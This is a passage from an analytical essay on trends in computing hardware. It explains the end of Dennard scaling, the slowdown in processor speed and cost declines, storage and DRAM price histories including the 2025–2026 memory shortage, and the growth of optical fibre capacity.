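where C is the capacitance (the charge needed per volt), V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of switches per second. Dennard's rule was to divide all of the transistor's dimensions, and the voltage, by the same factor k.

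Capacitance is proportional to the area of the switch divided by the thickness of its insulating layer. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so the capacitance falls by k. The current, I, also falls by k. The delay is the time the current needs to deliver the charge, C × V / I, so it changes by

(1/k × 1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k.

The transistor can therefore switch k times as often. Its power changes by

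1/k × 1/k² × k = 1/k².

Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, power per unit of area stays the same. This is called Dennard scaling.

If the voltage stays fixed while the frequency rises by a factor of k, the power per transistor is multiplied by 1/k × 1 × k = 1, so it stays the same. But k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power per unit of area rises by a factor of k². The table shows the effect of one generation of shrinking with k = 1.4, which doubles the number of transistors in a given area.

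| Quantity after one generation (before = 1) | Voltage falls with size | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Switches per joule | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With a fixed voltage and a rising clock speed, a chip would need about 30 times as much power per unit of area after five generations. Even at a constant clock speed, that power rises by 40 percent each generation unless designers leave some transistors idle.

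### Why the voltage stopped falling

Real chips never followed the rules exactly. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues compiled data on 790 processors in *CPU DB* and found that manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the smallest features on a chip were about 0.6 micrometres wide. The voltage then fell, but only with roughly the square root of feature size.

Between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and its Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold and voltage fell fourfold, while clock speed rose 200-fold. By the formula above, power per unit of area should have risen by a factor of 16 × 200 / 4², or 200, but it rose about 32-fold. Designers had avoided the rest of the increase with measures such as switching off the clock in idle parts of the chip. Danowitz and colleagues found that these savings had levelled off at about eightfold.

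Lowering the voltage further would have solved the problem, but leakage prevented it. A transistor is never completely off, and the current that leaks through it depends on its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts increases the leakage tenfold. That figure depends on temperature, not size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help.

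A transistor's speed depends on the gap between its supply voltage and its threshold voltage, so engineers had to lower both together, and lowering the threshold increased leakage. They could accept several tenfold increases while leakage was negligible, but by the mid-2000s it was too large. Danowitz and colleagues put it at around 30 percent of switching power in a well-optimised design. Another tenfold increase would have brought it to about three times the switching power, far more than the lower supply voltage could save.

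### Clock speed and single-thread performance

Clock speed stalled first. In slides on the slowdown, Thompson (2020) compares a 25 MHz processor from 1985 with a 3 GHz one from 2002, a rise of about 33 percent a year. At that pace, processors would have reached about 270 GHz by 2018, but they reached only about 4 GHz. The cores in Apple's 2025 M5 chip run at up to 4.60 GHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virtualized Windows 11 test shows Apple's M5 destroying Intel and AMD's best*, so clock speeds have risen only about 50 percent since 2002.

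Danowitz and colleagues estimate that faster transistors alone would have brought clock speeds to only about 500 MHz by the early 2010s. Designers got the rest of the increase mainly by dividing each instruction into more and shorter steps, like stations on an assembly line, so that the clock could tick faster. The number of steps grew from two in the 80386 to more than thirty in one version of the Pentium 4. This used a lot of energy, so when power became a limit, designers went back to fewer steps that each did more work. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also identifies power as the main reason that clock speeds stopped rising.

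Performance kept growing for longer than clock speed did because processors did more in each clock cycle. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook on computer architecture, charts the best processor scores on SPEC's integer programs, which work with whole numbers.

| Period | Growth in performance (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
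|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25 | 3.1 |
| 1986–2003 | 52 | 1.7 |
| 2003–2011 | 23 | 3.3 |
| 2011–2015 | under 12 | over 6 |
| 2015–2022 | 9 | 8.0 |

At these rates, performance rose about 15-fold from 2003 to 2022. Had it kept growing at 52 percent a year, it would have risen about 2,900-fold.

However, the years of 52 percent growth were exceptional. The textbook attributes about 35 percent a year to better chip technology and the rest to better processor design. In 2003, growth slowed to roughly its pace before 1986, and it became slower than in any earlier period on the chart only after 2011.

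The later rates may also overstate single-thread progress, because since 2007 the fastest scores have come from machines that automatically split some of the work between cores. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) supports the broad picture, although it also relies on SPEC scores. It shows a 28-fold gain from 1996 to 2004, or 52 percent a year, then about 20 percent a year to 2011. A Pentium from June 2011 scored 31.7 at 2.9 GHz, nearly four times the 8.1 that a Pentium 4 from February 2004 scored at a faster 3.2 GHz.

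Estimates of growth since 2015 depend on the end year. Thompson gives 4 percent a year for 2015 to 2018, less than half the textbook's rate for 2015 to 2022. If both are right, growth must have recovered to about 13 percent a year after 2018. Changes in the benchmark or in the number of cores could explain some of the difference.

Apple's recent chips are consistent with a modest recovery in single-thread speed growth. The M5 is about twice as fast on one thread as the M1 of November 2020, according to leaked benchmarks in PC Gamer's *Apple announces new M5 chip with double the per-core performance* (2025). That is growth of about 15 percent a year, still far below the pace of the 1990s. In one enthusiast's test, which Tom's Hardware describes with some caution, the M5 scored 68 percent higher than a fast Intel desktop processor. Part of the stall in ordinary PCs may therefore have been due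 to their designs rather than to a limit that every manufacturer faced.

### Several cores in place of one

In 2004 Intel cancelled its fastest single-core projects and joined other companies in putting several cores on each chip. The appeal follows from the power formula. If a core runs at 80 percent of its former speed, and this allows its voltage to fall by the same proportion, it uses 0.8³, or 51 percent, of its former power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can together do 1.6 times as much work.

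A bigger single core would have been a poor use of the extra transistors. In Danowitz and colleagues' data, adjusted for manufacturing technology, performance rises with about the 0.46th power of a core's area. Doubling the area therefore makes the core about 38 percent faster, whereas adding a second core can double the total work.

But the second core helps only if there is work to give it. Amdahl's law describes the limit. If a share *s* of a program has to run in order, and the rest divides perfectly among *N* cores, then

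speedup = 1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*].

If a tenth of the program is sequential, it runs 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/18), or 6.7, times as fast on 18 cores as on one. With 96 cores, it runs 9.1 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. The extra 78 cores increase the speed by only 37 percent, so the 18-core chip would run the program faster if each of its cores were 40 percent faster than those of the 96-core chip.

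In March 2026, Apple's 18-core M5 Max beat a 96-core Threadripper even on Geekbench's test of many cores working together (Tom's Hardware, *Apple's 18-core M5 Max beats 96-core Ryzen Threadripper Pro 9995WX in Geekbench*, 2026). The article attributes the result to the benchmark's weak scaling with the number of cores, so the result doesn't show that the Apple chip is faster at work that divides well among many cores.

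Multiple cores also shifted some of the work of improving performance to programmers. A faster core speeds up old programs without any changes, but to benefit from more cores, programmers have to find the parts of a task that can run at the same time. The textbook describes this as easy in some cases and a major new burden in many others.

### What happened to cost

These figures describe speed, not price. Coyle and Hampton estimated price trends separately for processors that run one task at a time and for processors that run many copies at once. They then added GPUs. Because they lacked usage data, they assumed GPUs made up 1 percent of use in 2006 and tried different growth rates. The table converts their estimates to ordinary percentages.

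| What the buyer wants | Fall in cost, 2000–2005 (% a year) | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integer task at a time, on a CPU | 22 | 13 | 5 |
| Many integer tasks at once, on a CPU | 44 | 22 | 11 |
| Arithmetic on a GPU (data from 2006) | – | 28 | 17 |
| Mixed use, GPUs reach 5% | 36 | 19 | 4 |
| Mixed use, GPUs reach 50% | 36 | 19 | 17 |

Coyle and Hampton's estimates put the first slowdown in the falling cost of computation around 2005, even with GPUs included. The cost then fell 19 percent a year, which is rapid by the standards of most products but about half the earlier rate. Coyle and Hampton nonetheless conclude that the cost kept falling rapidly and that the decline slowed only in the mid-2010s. Whether there was a second slowdown after 2015 depends on the share of computing done on GPUs. If GPUs reached half of all use by 2022, the pace hardly changed, but if they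 reached only 5 percent, it slowed sharply.

Their conclusion fits their performance data better. CPU throughput, the number of tasks a CPU finishes in a given time, kept improving at about its old rate until 2015. If throughput kept pace while cost per computation fell more slowly, buyers were probably paying more for chips with more cores.

The price of cloud computing, in which users rent time on a provider's machines, depends on competition as well as hardware. Coyle and Hampton found that Amazon's UK prices for hourly rental with no commitment, adjusted for performance, fell fastest around the end of 2013, when a rival entered the market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s. Prices fell faster for customers who committed for three years and paid in advance. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) reports that one such price fell from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to $0.62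 in October 2017.

That study's main finding was that the price of the cheapest single-precision FLOPS (floating-point operations per second on 32-bit numbers) was falling by a factor of ten only every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. The estimate comes from the theoretical peak speeds and launch prices of GPUs, which were then the cheapest source of such arithmetic. A separate set of benchmark scores and market prices gave a tenfold improvement every 12 years. Neither series slowed between 2011 and 2017, so any slowdown must have come earlier, or the older and newer series may measure different things.

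Coyle and Hampton's estimate for GPUs agrees with this after 2015, when it implies a tenfold gain every 12 years, but for 2006 to 2015 it implies one every seven years. They fitted a trend to 470 data points across the GPU market, whereas AI Impacts looked for the cheapest performance, and typical cards can improve faster than the best bargains. AI Impacts also warned that its data were messy and that the errors it had missed were likely to be ones that gave believable results.

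Progress looks much faster when different kinds of machine are compared. According to the textbook, an $800 phone now has as much performance as the fastest computer sold in 2000, which cost more than $100 million. Before adjusting for inflation, that is at least a 125,000-fold improvement in price-performance, or a doubling roughly every year and a half over 25 years. But part of the gain comes from comparing an expensive type of machine with a cheap one, because the fastest supercomputers have tended to cost more per calculation.

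### Energy and the cost of a transistor

Computation per joule also grew steadily, a trend known as Koomey's law. Wikipedia's article *Dennard scaling* gives a doubling time of about 18 months, and Dennard's rules predict a similar rate. If transistor density doubles every two years, switches per joule rise 2.8-fold in that time, doubling every 16 months. If voltage stays fixed, they rise only 1.4-fold, doubling every four years. Better designs can beat that rate, but they have to provide savings that once came with every new generation of transistors.

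Energy use matters to buyers even when electricity is a small part of their costs. If a chip can draw only 100 watts before it overheats, its computations per second are limited to 100 times its computations per joule. More transistors then help only if each operation uses less energy, or if designers use the extra transistors to avoid wasted work.

Extra transistors cost money even if they sit idle, a point that Hennessy (2020) makes in listing the causes of the slowdown. Their cost depends on two things that can move in opposite directions:

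cost per transistor = cost per unit area / working transistors per unit area.

A process that fits twice as many transistors in the same area halves the cost of each one only if the price per square millimetre stays the same. If the area costs 50 percent more, each transistor costs 25 percent less, and if the area costs twice as much, there is no saving. Chipmakers generally negotiate silicon wafer prices in private, so published claims about the cost of the newest processes of 2025 and 2026 rely heavily on leaks and estimates, and are too weak to establish whether leading-edge transistors are still getting cheaper.

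The slowdown in transistor counts is better documented. By the textbook's estimate, a 2022 processor would have had about 106 billion transistors if Moore's law had held since the 2010 edition. Apple's M2 had 20 billion, about a fifth as many. This probably exaggerates the shortfall, because the M2 was a laptop chip and larger chips were on sale. But even a fivefold shortfall is much smaller than the nearly 200-fold shortfall in performance, so fewer transistors can explain only a small part of the stall.

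### Whose trend broke

Growth in single-thread speed clearly slowed, then slowed further after 2011 and again around 2015. The end of Dennard scaling explains the timing of the first slowdown. Amdahl's law, the slower growth of transistor counts and the exhaustion of easy improvements in processor design help explain the later ones.

Prices of ordinary processors also fell more slowly. Coyle and Hampton found that CPU prices fell by an average of about 21 percent a year, in logarithmic terms, from 2005 to 2015. Nordhaus found nearly the same rate, 22 percent, for computers from 1975 to 1985, before the acceleration of the late 1980s. The comparison is rough because one series covers chips and the other whole machines, but it suggests that the slowdown of 2005 had a precedent. From 2015 to 2022, CPU prices fell by an average of about 3 percent a year, more slowly than computer prices fell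 in any period Nordhaus measured after 1945.

How much buyers gained after 2005 depended mainly on whether their work could be divided into tasks that run at the same time. By Coyle and Hampton's estimates, the cost of running integer tasks one at a time fell about sixfold between 2005 and 2022, while the cost of running many at once fell about 28-fold. The cost of arithmetic on GPUs fell about 70-fold from 2006. Even for work that could be divided, costs fell far more slowly than before. At the 2000 to 2005 pace, they would have fallen about 20,000-fold by 2022, although five years is a short basis for a seventeen-year projection.

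Developers could avoid most of the stall for neural networks by running them on GPUs, and later on chips built for them, but they had no such alternative for programs in which each step depends on the one before.

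## The cost of disk, flash and memory

The price of storing a bit has followed a different trend from the price of computing. Magnetic disks and flash chips keep data when the power is off, while DRAM, a computer's working memory, is much faster but loses its contents.

The longest price series for disks and DRAM come from John McCallum, a retired computer scientist whose computer data Nordhaus also used. For disks, he generally recorded the lowest price he could find at each date, according to his note in Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024). Stanford DAM's *Memory Prices*, a public dataset, extends both series to 2026 with Amazon prices, but it has no comparably long record for flash.

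### Magnetic disks

A disk drive stores each bit in a small patch of magnetic material on a spinning platter. The platters, motor and moving arm cost about the same however many bits fit on the surface, so

cost per bit = cost of the drive / (recording surface × areal density)

where areal density is the number of bits per square inch. The first commercial drive, which IBM shipped in 1956, held 3.75 megabytes on 50 large disks, according to the Computer History Museum's *1956*. Computerworld reports that density then rose from a few thousand bits per square inch to 1.33 trillion by about 2017, which is growth of nearly 40 percent a year.

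Computerworld also reports that the cost of disk storage fell by 41 percent a year, which is probably too high. Its headline has the price of a gigabyte falling from $1 million to 2 cents, which would take only 34 years at that rate. Spread over five or six decades, the same fall is 26 to 30 percent a year. The storage a dollar bought therefore grew by 34 to 43 percent a year, which is close to the growth rate of density, so density can explain nearly all of the long decline in price.

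At first, the main difficulty was reading smaller patches. Early drives used an inductive head, a coil in which each passing patch produces a brief voltage. Smaller patches produce weaker voltages. In the early 1990s IBM introduced magnetoresistive heads, whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. They respond to the field rather than to its rate of change, so they can read much smaller patches. A more sensitive version followed in 1997. Density had been growing by roughly 30 percent a year, but growth rose to about 60 percent a year for most of the 1990s, and density nearly doubled every year around 2000.

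Heat then became the main obstacle. Each patch consists of many magnetic grains, and heat can reverse a grain that is too small. The average time before this happens is roughly

time = 10⁻⁹ seconds × e^(KV / kT)

where K measures how firmly the material holds its magnetic direction, V is the volume of the grain, and kT is the thermal energy. If KV is 60 times kT, a grain lasts about 3.6 billion years. If the volume halves, it lasts about three hours. A material with a higher K can hold smaller grains steady, but the write head may then be too weak to reverse them on purpose.

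Perpendicular recording, which reached the market in 2005, magnetises grains vertically rather than along the disk's surface. Grains can then be narrow but tall, which preserves some of their volume, and a soft magnetic layer underneath strengthens the writing field. Heat-assisted recording uses a laser to warm each spot as the head writes to it. This briefly lowers K, and the data become stable again as the spot cools. Seagate began shipping heat-assisted drives in volume in 2024, almost twenty years after perpendicular recording. For much of that time, density grew by only about 10% a year, as one would expect when the next technology is late.

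Each of these techniques first appeared in drives that were only moderately denser than the previous generation, so none of them brought a jump. Magnetoresistive heads did change the rate of improvement, while perpendicular recording mainly postponed the slowdown.

AI Impacts (2015) found that the price of cheap storage fell by a factor of about three million between 1985 and 2015, an average of tenfold every 4.6 years. Nearly all of the decline came before 2011, at about 44 percent a year, and the price barely fell after that.

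The flat years began in October 2011, when floods in Thailand closed factories that made a large share of the world's hard drives and their parts. Some retail prices doubled within weeks. The factories largely recovered within about a year. If density had still been doubling every year, prices would soon have fallen far below their old level, but in 2015 they were roughly the same as before the floods. The floods explain the sudden rise, and slow density growth probably explains most of the lost progress. Mergers also left only three large manufacturers at about this time, which may have weakened competition.

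### Flash

A flash chip stores data as electric charge trapped in cells and has no moving parts. Its cost per bit is the cost of processing a silicon wafer divided by the number of working bits on the wafer. Manufacturers increased that number first by shrinking the cells and then by storing more bits in each one.

A cell that holds *n* bits needs 2ⁿ distinguishable levels of charge, so two bits need four levels and four bits need sixteen. Going from one bit to two doubles the capacity, but going from three to four adds only a third. The gaps between levels also get narrower, which makes the cells slower and causes them to wear out sooner.

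By the early 2010s, flash cells were so small and close together that they disturbed one another's charge. Instead of shrinking them further, manufacturers began stacking them, with 24 layers in 2013 and more than 300 in recent chips. They deposit the layers one at a time and then etch holes through the whole stack, so a single patterning step creates cells in every layer. In the invented example below, the steps that all layers share cost as much as adding 50 layers, so the relative cost per bit is (50 + number of layers) / number of layers.

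| Layers | Relative cost per bit | Saving from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.08 | – |
| 48 | 2.04 | 34% |
| 96 | 1.52 | 26% |
| 192 | 1.26 | 17% |
| 384 | 1.13 | 10% |

The first stacks spread the shared cost over only a few layers, so a manufacturer that switches to stacking saves little at first. The savings come over the next few generations and then shrink, unless each layer also becomes cheaper to add. Stacking was therefore much more likely to change how fast flash prices fell than to cause a sudden drop.

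Around 2010, when flash drives were entering the market for ordinary computers, a gigabyte of flash cost roughly $2 to $3, about thirty times as much as a gigabyte of disk. But flash is much faster at random reads. A disk has to move its arm, which takes about 8 milliseconds, and then wait for the right part of the platter to come round. At 7,200 turns a minute, that wait averages half a turn, or 4.2 milliseconds, so a disk can do about 80 random reads a second. A flash read takes about a tenth of a millisecond, so a flash drive can do about 10,000 a second.

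A flash drive that cost the same as a disk therefore held about a thirtieth as much data but did more than a hundred times as many random reads. The arrival of flash was a large jump in reads per dollar, but it did not set a record for bits per dollar.

Flash prices then fell by roughly a quarter a year, faster than disk prices, and by the early 2020s the gap had narrowed to about threefold. Flash replaced disks in most laptops even though it never matched their cost per bit, so a chart of the cheapest storage at each date could leave it out. The storage series that Nagy and colleagues tested, which runs from punch cards to optical disks, does not include flash.

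### DRAM

A DRAM cell consists of a transistor and a capacitor, which stores a bit as electric charge. To read the bit, the transistor connects the capacitor to a long wire, and the charge shifts the wire's voltage by

shift = (V / 2) × C_cell / (C_cell + C_wire)

where V is the supply voltage and the two C terms are the capacitances of the cell and the wire. If the cell has a quarter of the wire's capacitance, the shift is 20 percent of V / 2. If it has only an eighth, the shift is 11 percent and much harder to distinguish from noise. The charge also leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second, and a smaller capacitor runs down sooner. In a processor, lower capacitance is an advantage because it saves power. In DRAM, designers have to keep the capacitance nearly constant while everything around it shrinks.

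A thinner insulator would raise the capacitance but leak more, so designers have instead preserved the capacitor's surface area by making it a tall, narrow cylinder. Halving the cylinder's footprint divides its diameter by 1.41, so its height must grow by the same factor to keep the area of its side constant. This doubles the ratio of height to width. Five halvings would multiply that ratio by 32, making the cylinder hard to etch and liable to lean against its neighbours.

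Bergal (2020) calculates from McCallum's data that the price of a gigabyte of DRAM fell by 36 percent a year between 1957 and 2020, but by only 15 percent a year from 2010. A second dataset shows rates of 33 and 12 percent, although it may share sources with McCallum's.

The table shows the decline by period. Its prices come from McCallum's series as reported in Rambler's *Исследование показало, что память подешевела в миллиарды раз* and IlSoftware.it's *Prezzi delle memorie dal 1957 al 2026*. Most are rounded, and none are adjusted for inflation.

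| Period | Price per gigabyte, start to end | Fall (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1975 | $5.2 billion to $180 million | 20 |
| 1975–1990 | $180 million to $100,000 | 39 |
| 1990–1999 | $100,000 to $840 | 41 |
| 1999–2009 | $840 to $10 | 36 |
| 2009–2024 | $10 to $1.53 | 12 |

Memory prices began falling faster at about the time chips replaced magnetic cores, small ferrite rings that workers threaded with wire. Data for those years are sparse. Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024), a version of the same series, has entries for 1965, 1970 and 1973 but none in between. Prices could have dropped suddenly by a factor of a few between these entries. A sudden tenfold drop is less likely, because it would leave only a threefold fall for the rest of the period from 1960 to 1975.

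McCallum's series contains one apparent jump, a 79-fold fall in price from $411 billion a gigabyte in 1957 to $5.2 billion in 1960. At the long-run rate, a fall that large would have taken almost ten years. It probably reflects a change in what McCallum recorded more than a new invention, because the 1957 price is for memory built from individual transistor switches, and magnetic cores were already on the market by then.

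The capacitor is a plausible reason for the slowdown after 2010, and market concentration may be another. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together had about 90 percent of DRAM revenue in late 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). With so few sellers, prices can stay high even when costs fall.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

DRAM prices began to rise steeply in the autumn of 2025, as cloud companies bought memory for AI data centres. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers moved capacity to server memory and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM used beside AI chips. High-bandwidth memory competes for production capacity with ordinary DDR5, the current standard, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025), so the shift left less memory for other buyers.

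The rise surprised even specialists. The table shows the market research firm TrendForce's successive forecasts of contract prices, the prices large buyers negotiate with manufacturers. The last outcome comes from Engadget's *Here's how much RAM cost in 2020 vs. 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Earlier forecast | Revised forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 8–13% | 18–23% | 45–50% |
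| First quarter of 2026 | 55–60% | 90–95% | 93–98% |

Together, the two outcomes nearly tripled the price in six months. Engadget also reports that HP expected memory and storage to rise from 15–18 percent of the cost of its PC parts in one quarter to about 35 percent for 2026. If the cost of other components stayed the same, memory and storage would have to cost 2.5 to 3 times as much, which would raise the total cost of parts by more than 25 percent.

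In the third quarter of 2026, global DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by about 4 percent, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. These figures imply that the average price rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. Part of this rise may come from a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

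Spot prices, which apply to immediate sales outside long contracts, rose much further. PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%* reports that the price of a 16-gigabit DDR4 chip, an older type, rose 23-fold, from about $3.20 in March 2025 to $74.10 about a year later. Most memory does not sell at spot prices, so this increase is a poor guide to what the average buyer paid.

Flash prices rose less. TechSpot (2026) puts the increase at 50 to 100 percent by August 2026, enough to undo one to two years of earlier decline.

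### How many years the rise undid

A 4.5-fold price rise cancels 9 to 12 years of DRAM's price decline at the rates Bergal found after 2010, but only about three and a half years at the long-run rate. The post-2010 rates are the better comparison because they describe the trend that the shortage interrupted. By AI Impacts' conversion, the rise is about as large as a ten-year discontinuity, but with prices going up instead of down.

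Retail prices give a wider range. In October 2026 the cheapest 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit in Engadget's comparison cost $454, or about $14 a gigabyte. Memory fell below $10 a gigabyte in McCallum's series in 2008 or 2009, so the price had returned to its level of at least 17 years earlier. TechSpot reports that the computer scientist Daniel Lemire similarly found that memory prices had returned to 2007 levels.

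The cheapest DDR4 kit cost $198, or about $6 a gigabyte. McCallum's series first reached that price between 2009 and 2012, so one could say the rise undid about 15 years of progress. But DRAM also rose to about $7 during a shortage in 2017 and 2018, so prices were no worse than they had been eight years earlier. Adjusting for general inflation since 2010 makes the setback somewhat smaller by either comparison.

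Rambler gives a current price of only about $3 a gigabyte, taken from the Stanford data. The figure may predate much of the rise or be for the cheapest module of any generation.

### A market shock

The evidence is against a technical reversal, in which each bit would become more expensive to produce, for example because a new process yielded fewer working cells per wafer. SemiAnalysis estimates that a wafer made with the recent 1c DRAM process can hold about 70 percent more bits than one made with the older 1a process, if the share of working chips is the same. The two processes entered production about four years apart, so bits per wafer grew by about 14 percent a year. If wafers cost the same, the cost per bit would fall by about 12 percent a year, close to the slow rate of price decline before the shortage.

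The price of old chips is even clearer evidence. *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago* (Sozinov, 2026) reports that an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost 8.6 times as much in September 2026 as it had ten years before. The price rose because manufacturers had cut production in favour of newer and more profitable memory, not because they had become worse at making DDR4.

The previous slump probably contributed to the recent price rise. Micron's average DRAM price fell by almost half in its 2023 financial year, and the company cut investment and production, according to Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026). Over the next three years, the price rose by a little over 10 percent, then more than 40 percent, then about 180 percent. The 2026 average is therefore a little more than twice the 2022 level, so part of the recent rise was a recovery from unusually low prices.

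After earlier shortages, the price of DRAM resumed its fall. During one such shortage, in 1999 and 2000, it rose from about $840 to $2,350 a gigabyte. The usual decline of 36 percent a year could cancel a rise of that size in a little over two years. If prices fell by 12 to 15 percent a year, cancelling the present rise would take about a decade, so they would fall back quickly only if new factories or weaker demand reduced manufacturers' profit margins.

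Forecasts from November 2026 show prices rising more slowly but not falling. TrendForce expected DRAM prices to rise by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027 and by no more than 5 percent in each of the last two quarters of that year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Spot prices for DDR4 had begun to fall, with the 8-gigabit chip down about 7 percent in three weeks, while DDR5 prices were still rising, according to GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* (2026).

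A market shock can still limit how much computing a budget buys. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (August 2026) projected that memory would account for 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, with their total capital spending growing by 50 percent between the two years. If so, spending on memory would more than double, and spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9 percent.

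## Communication capacity from telegraph to optical fibre

The speed of a communication link can mean its capacity, the number of bits it carries per second, or its delay, the time a message takes to arrive. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the delay from days to hours, but it carried only a few words an hour. Optical fibre raised capacity by several orders of magnitude, although signals travel through it slightly more slowly than through a good copper cable. Whether an invention brought a jump therefore depends on which measure one plots.

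### Bit rate and distance

Signals weaken as they travel, so a long link needs repeaters, devices that restore the signal along the way. Engineers compare links by

bandwidth-distance product = bit rate × repeater spacing.

A link that carries 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) with a repeater every 10 kilometres has a bit rate-distance product of 1 gigabit-kilometre per second. Spacing matters because repeaters are expensive to install, power and maintain, especially under the sea. A 6,000-kilometre cable needs about 6,000 repeaters if they are one kilometre apart, but about 120 if they are 50 kilometres apart.

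Bit rate alone would be a misleading measure because engineers can trade it against distance. In a fibre, each pulse of light spreads out as it travels, an effect called dispersion, until it overlaps with its neighbours. Faster signals have pulses closer together, so they overlap after a shorter distance and need closer repeaters. Faster signals also need closer repeaters in a coaxial cable, because higher frequencies lose power more quickly.

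If a cable loses *a* decibels per kilometre, then after L kilometres

share of power left = 10^(−*a*L/10).

In optical fibre with a loss of 20 decibels per kilometre, 1 percent of the power is left after one kilometre, and reducing the loss to 0.2 decibels per kilometre extends that distance to 100 kilometres.

### One limit after another

Early electrical telegraphs sent a few bits per second at most. Coaxial cable, in which a tube-shaped conductor surrounds a central wire, could carry much higher frequencies than twisted pairs of wires. The first coaxial link carried 300 telephone calls at once in 1940. But the cable's losses rise steeply at high frequencies, so the most advanced coaxial system, which entered service in 1975 and carried 274 Mbit/s, needed a repeater about every kilometre.

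Glass fibre lost much less light once manufacturers learned to purify the glass. In the 1960s a fibre lost 90 percent of its light within a few metres. The American company Corning got the loss below 20 decibels per kilometre in 1970, and a Japanese group reached 0.2 in 1979, close to the minimum set by scattering in the glass. According to *Optical Communications*, a signal loses half its power over 15 to 20 kilometres of good fibre, compared with a few hundred metres of conventional coaxial cable.

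The first commercial fibre systems got only part of this benefit, because their lasers emitted light at a wavelength that still lost about 3 decibels per kilometre in the glass. Later lasers emitted at 1.3 and then 1.55 micrometres, where the loss is lower. Single-mode fibre, with a core so thin that light can take only one path, removed the dispersion caused by light taking several paths of different lengths.

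| Commercial system | Year | Bit rate | Repeater spacing | Product (gigabit-km per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best coaxial cable | 1975 | 274 Mbit/s | 1 km | 0.27 |
| First fibre | 1980 | 45 Mbit/s | 10 km | 0.45 |
| Single-mode fibre, 1.3 micrometres | 1987 | 1.7 Gbit/s | 50 km | 85 |
| Single-mode fibre, 1.55 micrometres | 1990 | 2.5 Gbit/s | about 100 km | 250 |

The first fibre system was slower than the best coaxial cable and beat it only on distance. But Bell Labs chose single-mode fibre for its next transoceanic cables in 1980, according to a history published by Optica, the optics society.

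The next limit was the repeater, which turned the light into an electrical signal, cleaned it up and sent it on with a new laser, so it could go no faster than its electronics. The erbium-doped fibre amplifier of 1989 amplifies the light without converting it to an electrical signal. It is a length of fibre containing erbium, which a laser energises so that it amplifies passing light several hundredfold. It works across a band about 3 terahertz wide, according to another Optica history, far more than one signal needs. Engineers could therefore send many signals through one fibre at different wavelengths and amplify them all together, a technique called wavelength-division multiplexing.

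Laboratory capacity then doubled about every eight months and reached 1 terabit per second (Tbit/s) by 1996, about 400 times the 1990 figure. Laser Focus World's *Photonic Frontiers* describes a Bell Labs experiment, reported in December 1994, that sent 16 channels of 2.5 Gbit/s through 1,420 kilometres of fibre with 14 amplifiers. By 1999 a Japanese laboratory had sent 50 channels of 10 Gbit/s through 4,000 kilometres.

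Amplifiers also changed which distance is used in the product of bit rate and distance. In the 1994 experiment they were about 100 kilometres apart, but the signal stayed in optical form for the full 1,420 kilometres. Using the full distance makes the product 14 times as large as using the amplifier spacing. Part of the gain on a long-run chart therefore comes from measuring the full distance instead of the spacing between devices, although amplifiers did reduce the electronics needed.

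Receivers still wasted most of the spectrum because they detected only whether the light was on or off. A coherent receiver also measures the light's phase, the position of the wave in its cycle. With four phases and two polarisations (directions in which the wave vibrates), each pulse carries four bits instead of one. Digital processing can then correct much of the dispersion after the light arrives. Researchers worked on coherent receivers in the 1980s, mainly to detect weaker signals, but dropped them when amplifiers solved that problem. Research resumed after 2000, and coherent receivers reached the market near the end of the decade.

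### A 27-year jump or none

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) tests three series for discontinuities of more than ten years: the bandwidth-distance product of all technologies from 1840 to 2015, that of fibre alone from 1975 to 2000, and transatlantic capacity from 1956 to 2018. AI Impacts concluded that there were probably none, and that radio probably wasn't a discontinuity in message speed either. According to a January 2023 notice, the page contains uncorrected errors, but they probably don't affect the overall conclusion.

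Whether the first series contains a discontinuity depends on the assumed trend. If the trend is exponential, optical fibre arrived 27 years early. The product had been growing by about 11 percent a year in the coaxial era, so 27 years of growth would have multiplied it by about 17. The next two or three developments also count as discontinuities, depending on where one starts a new trend. If the trend is a double exponential, nothing in the series is more than ten years early. AI Impacts thinks this curve fits better, so it reports no discontinuity.

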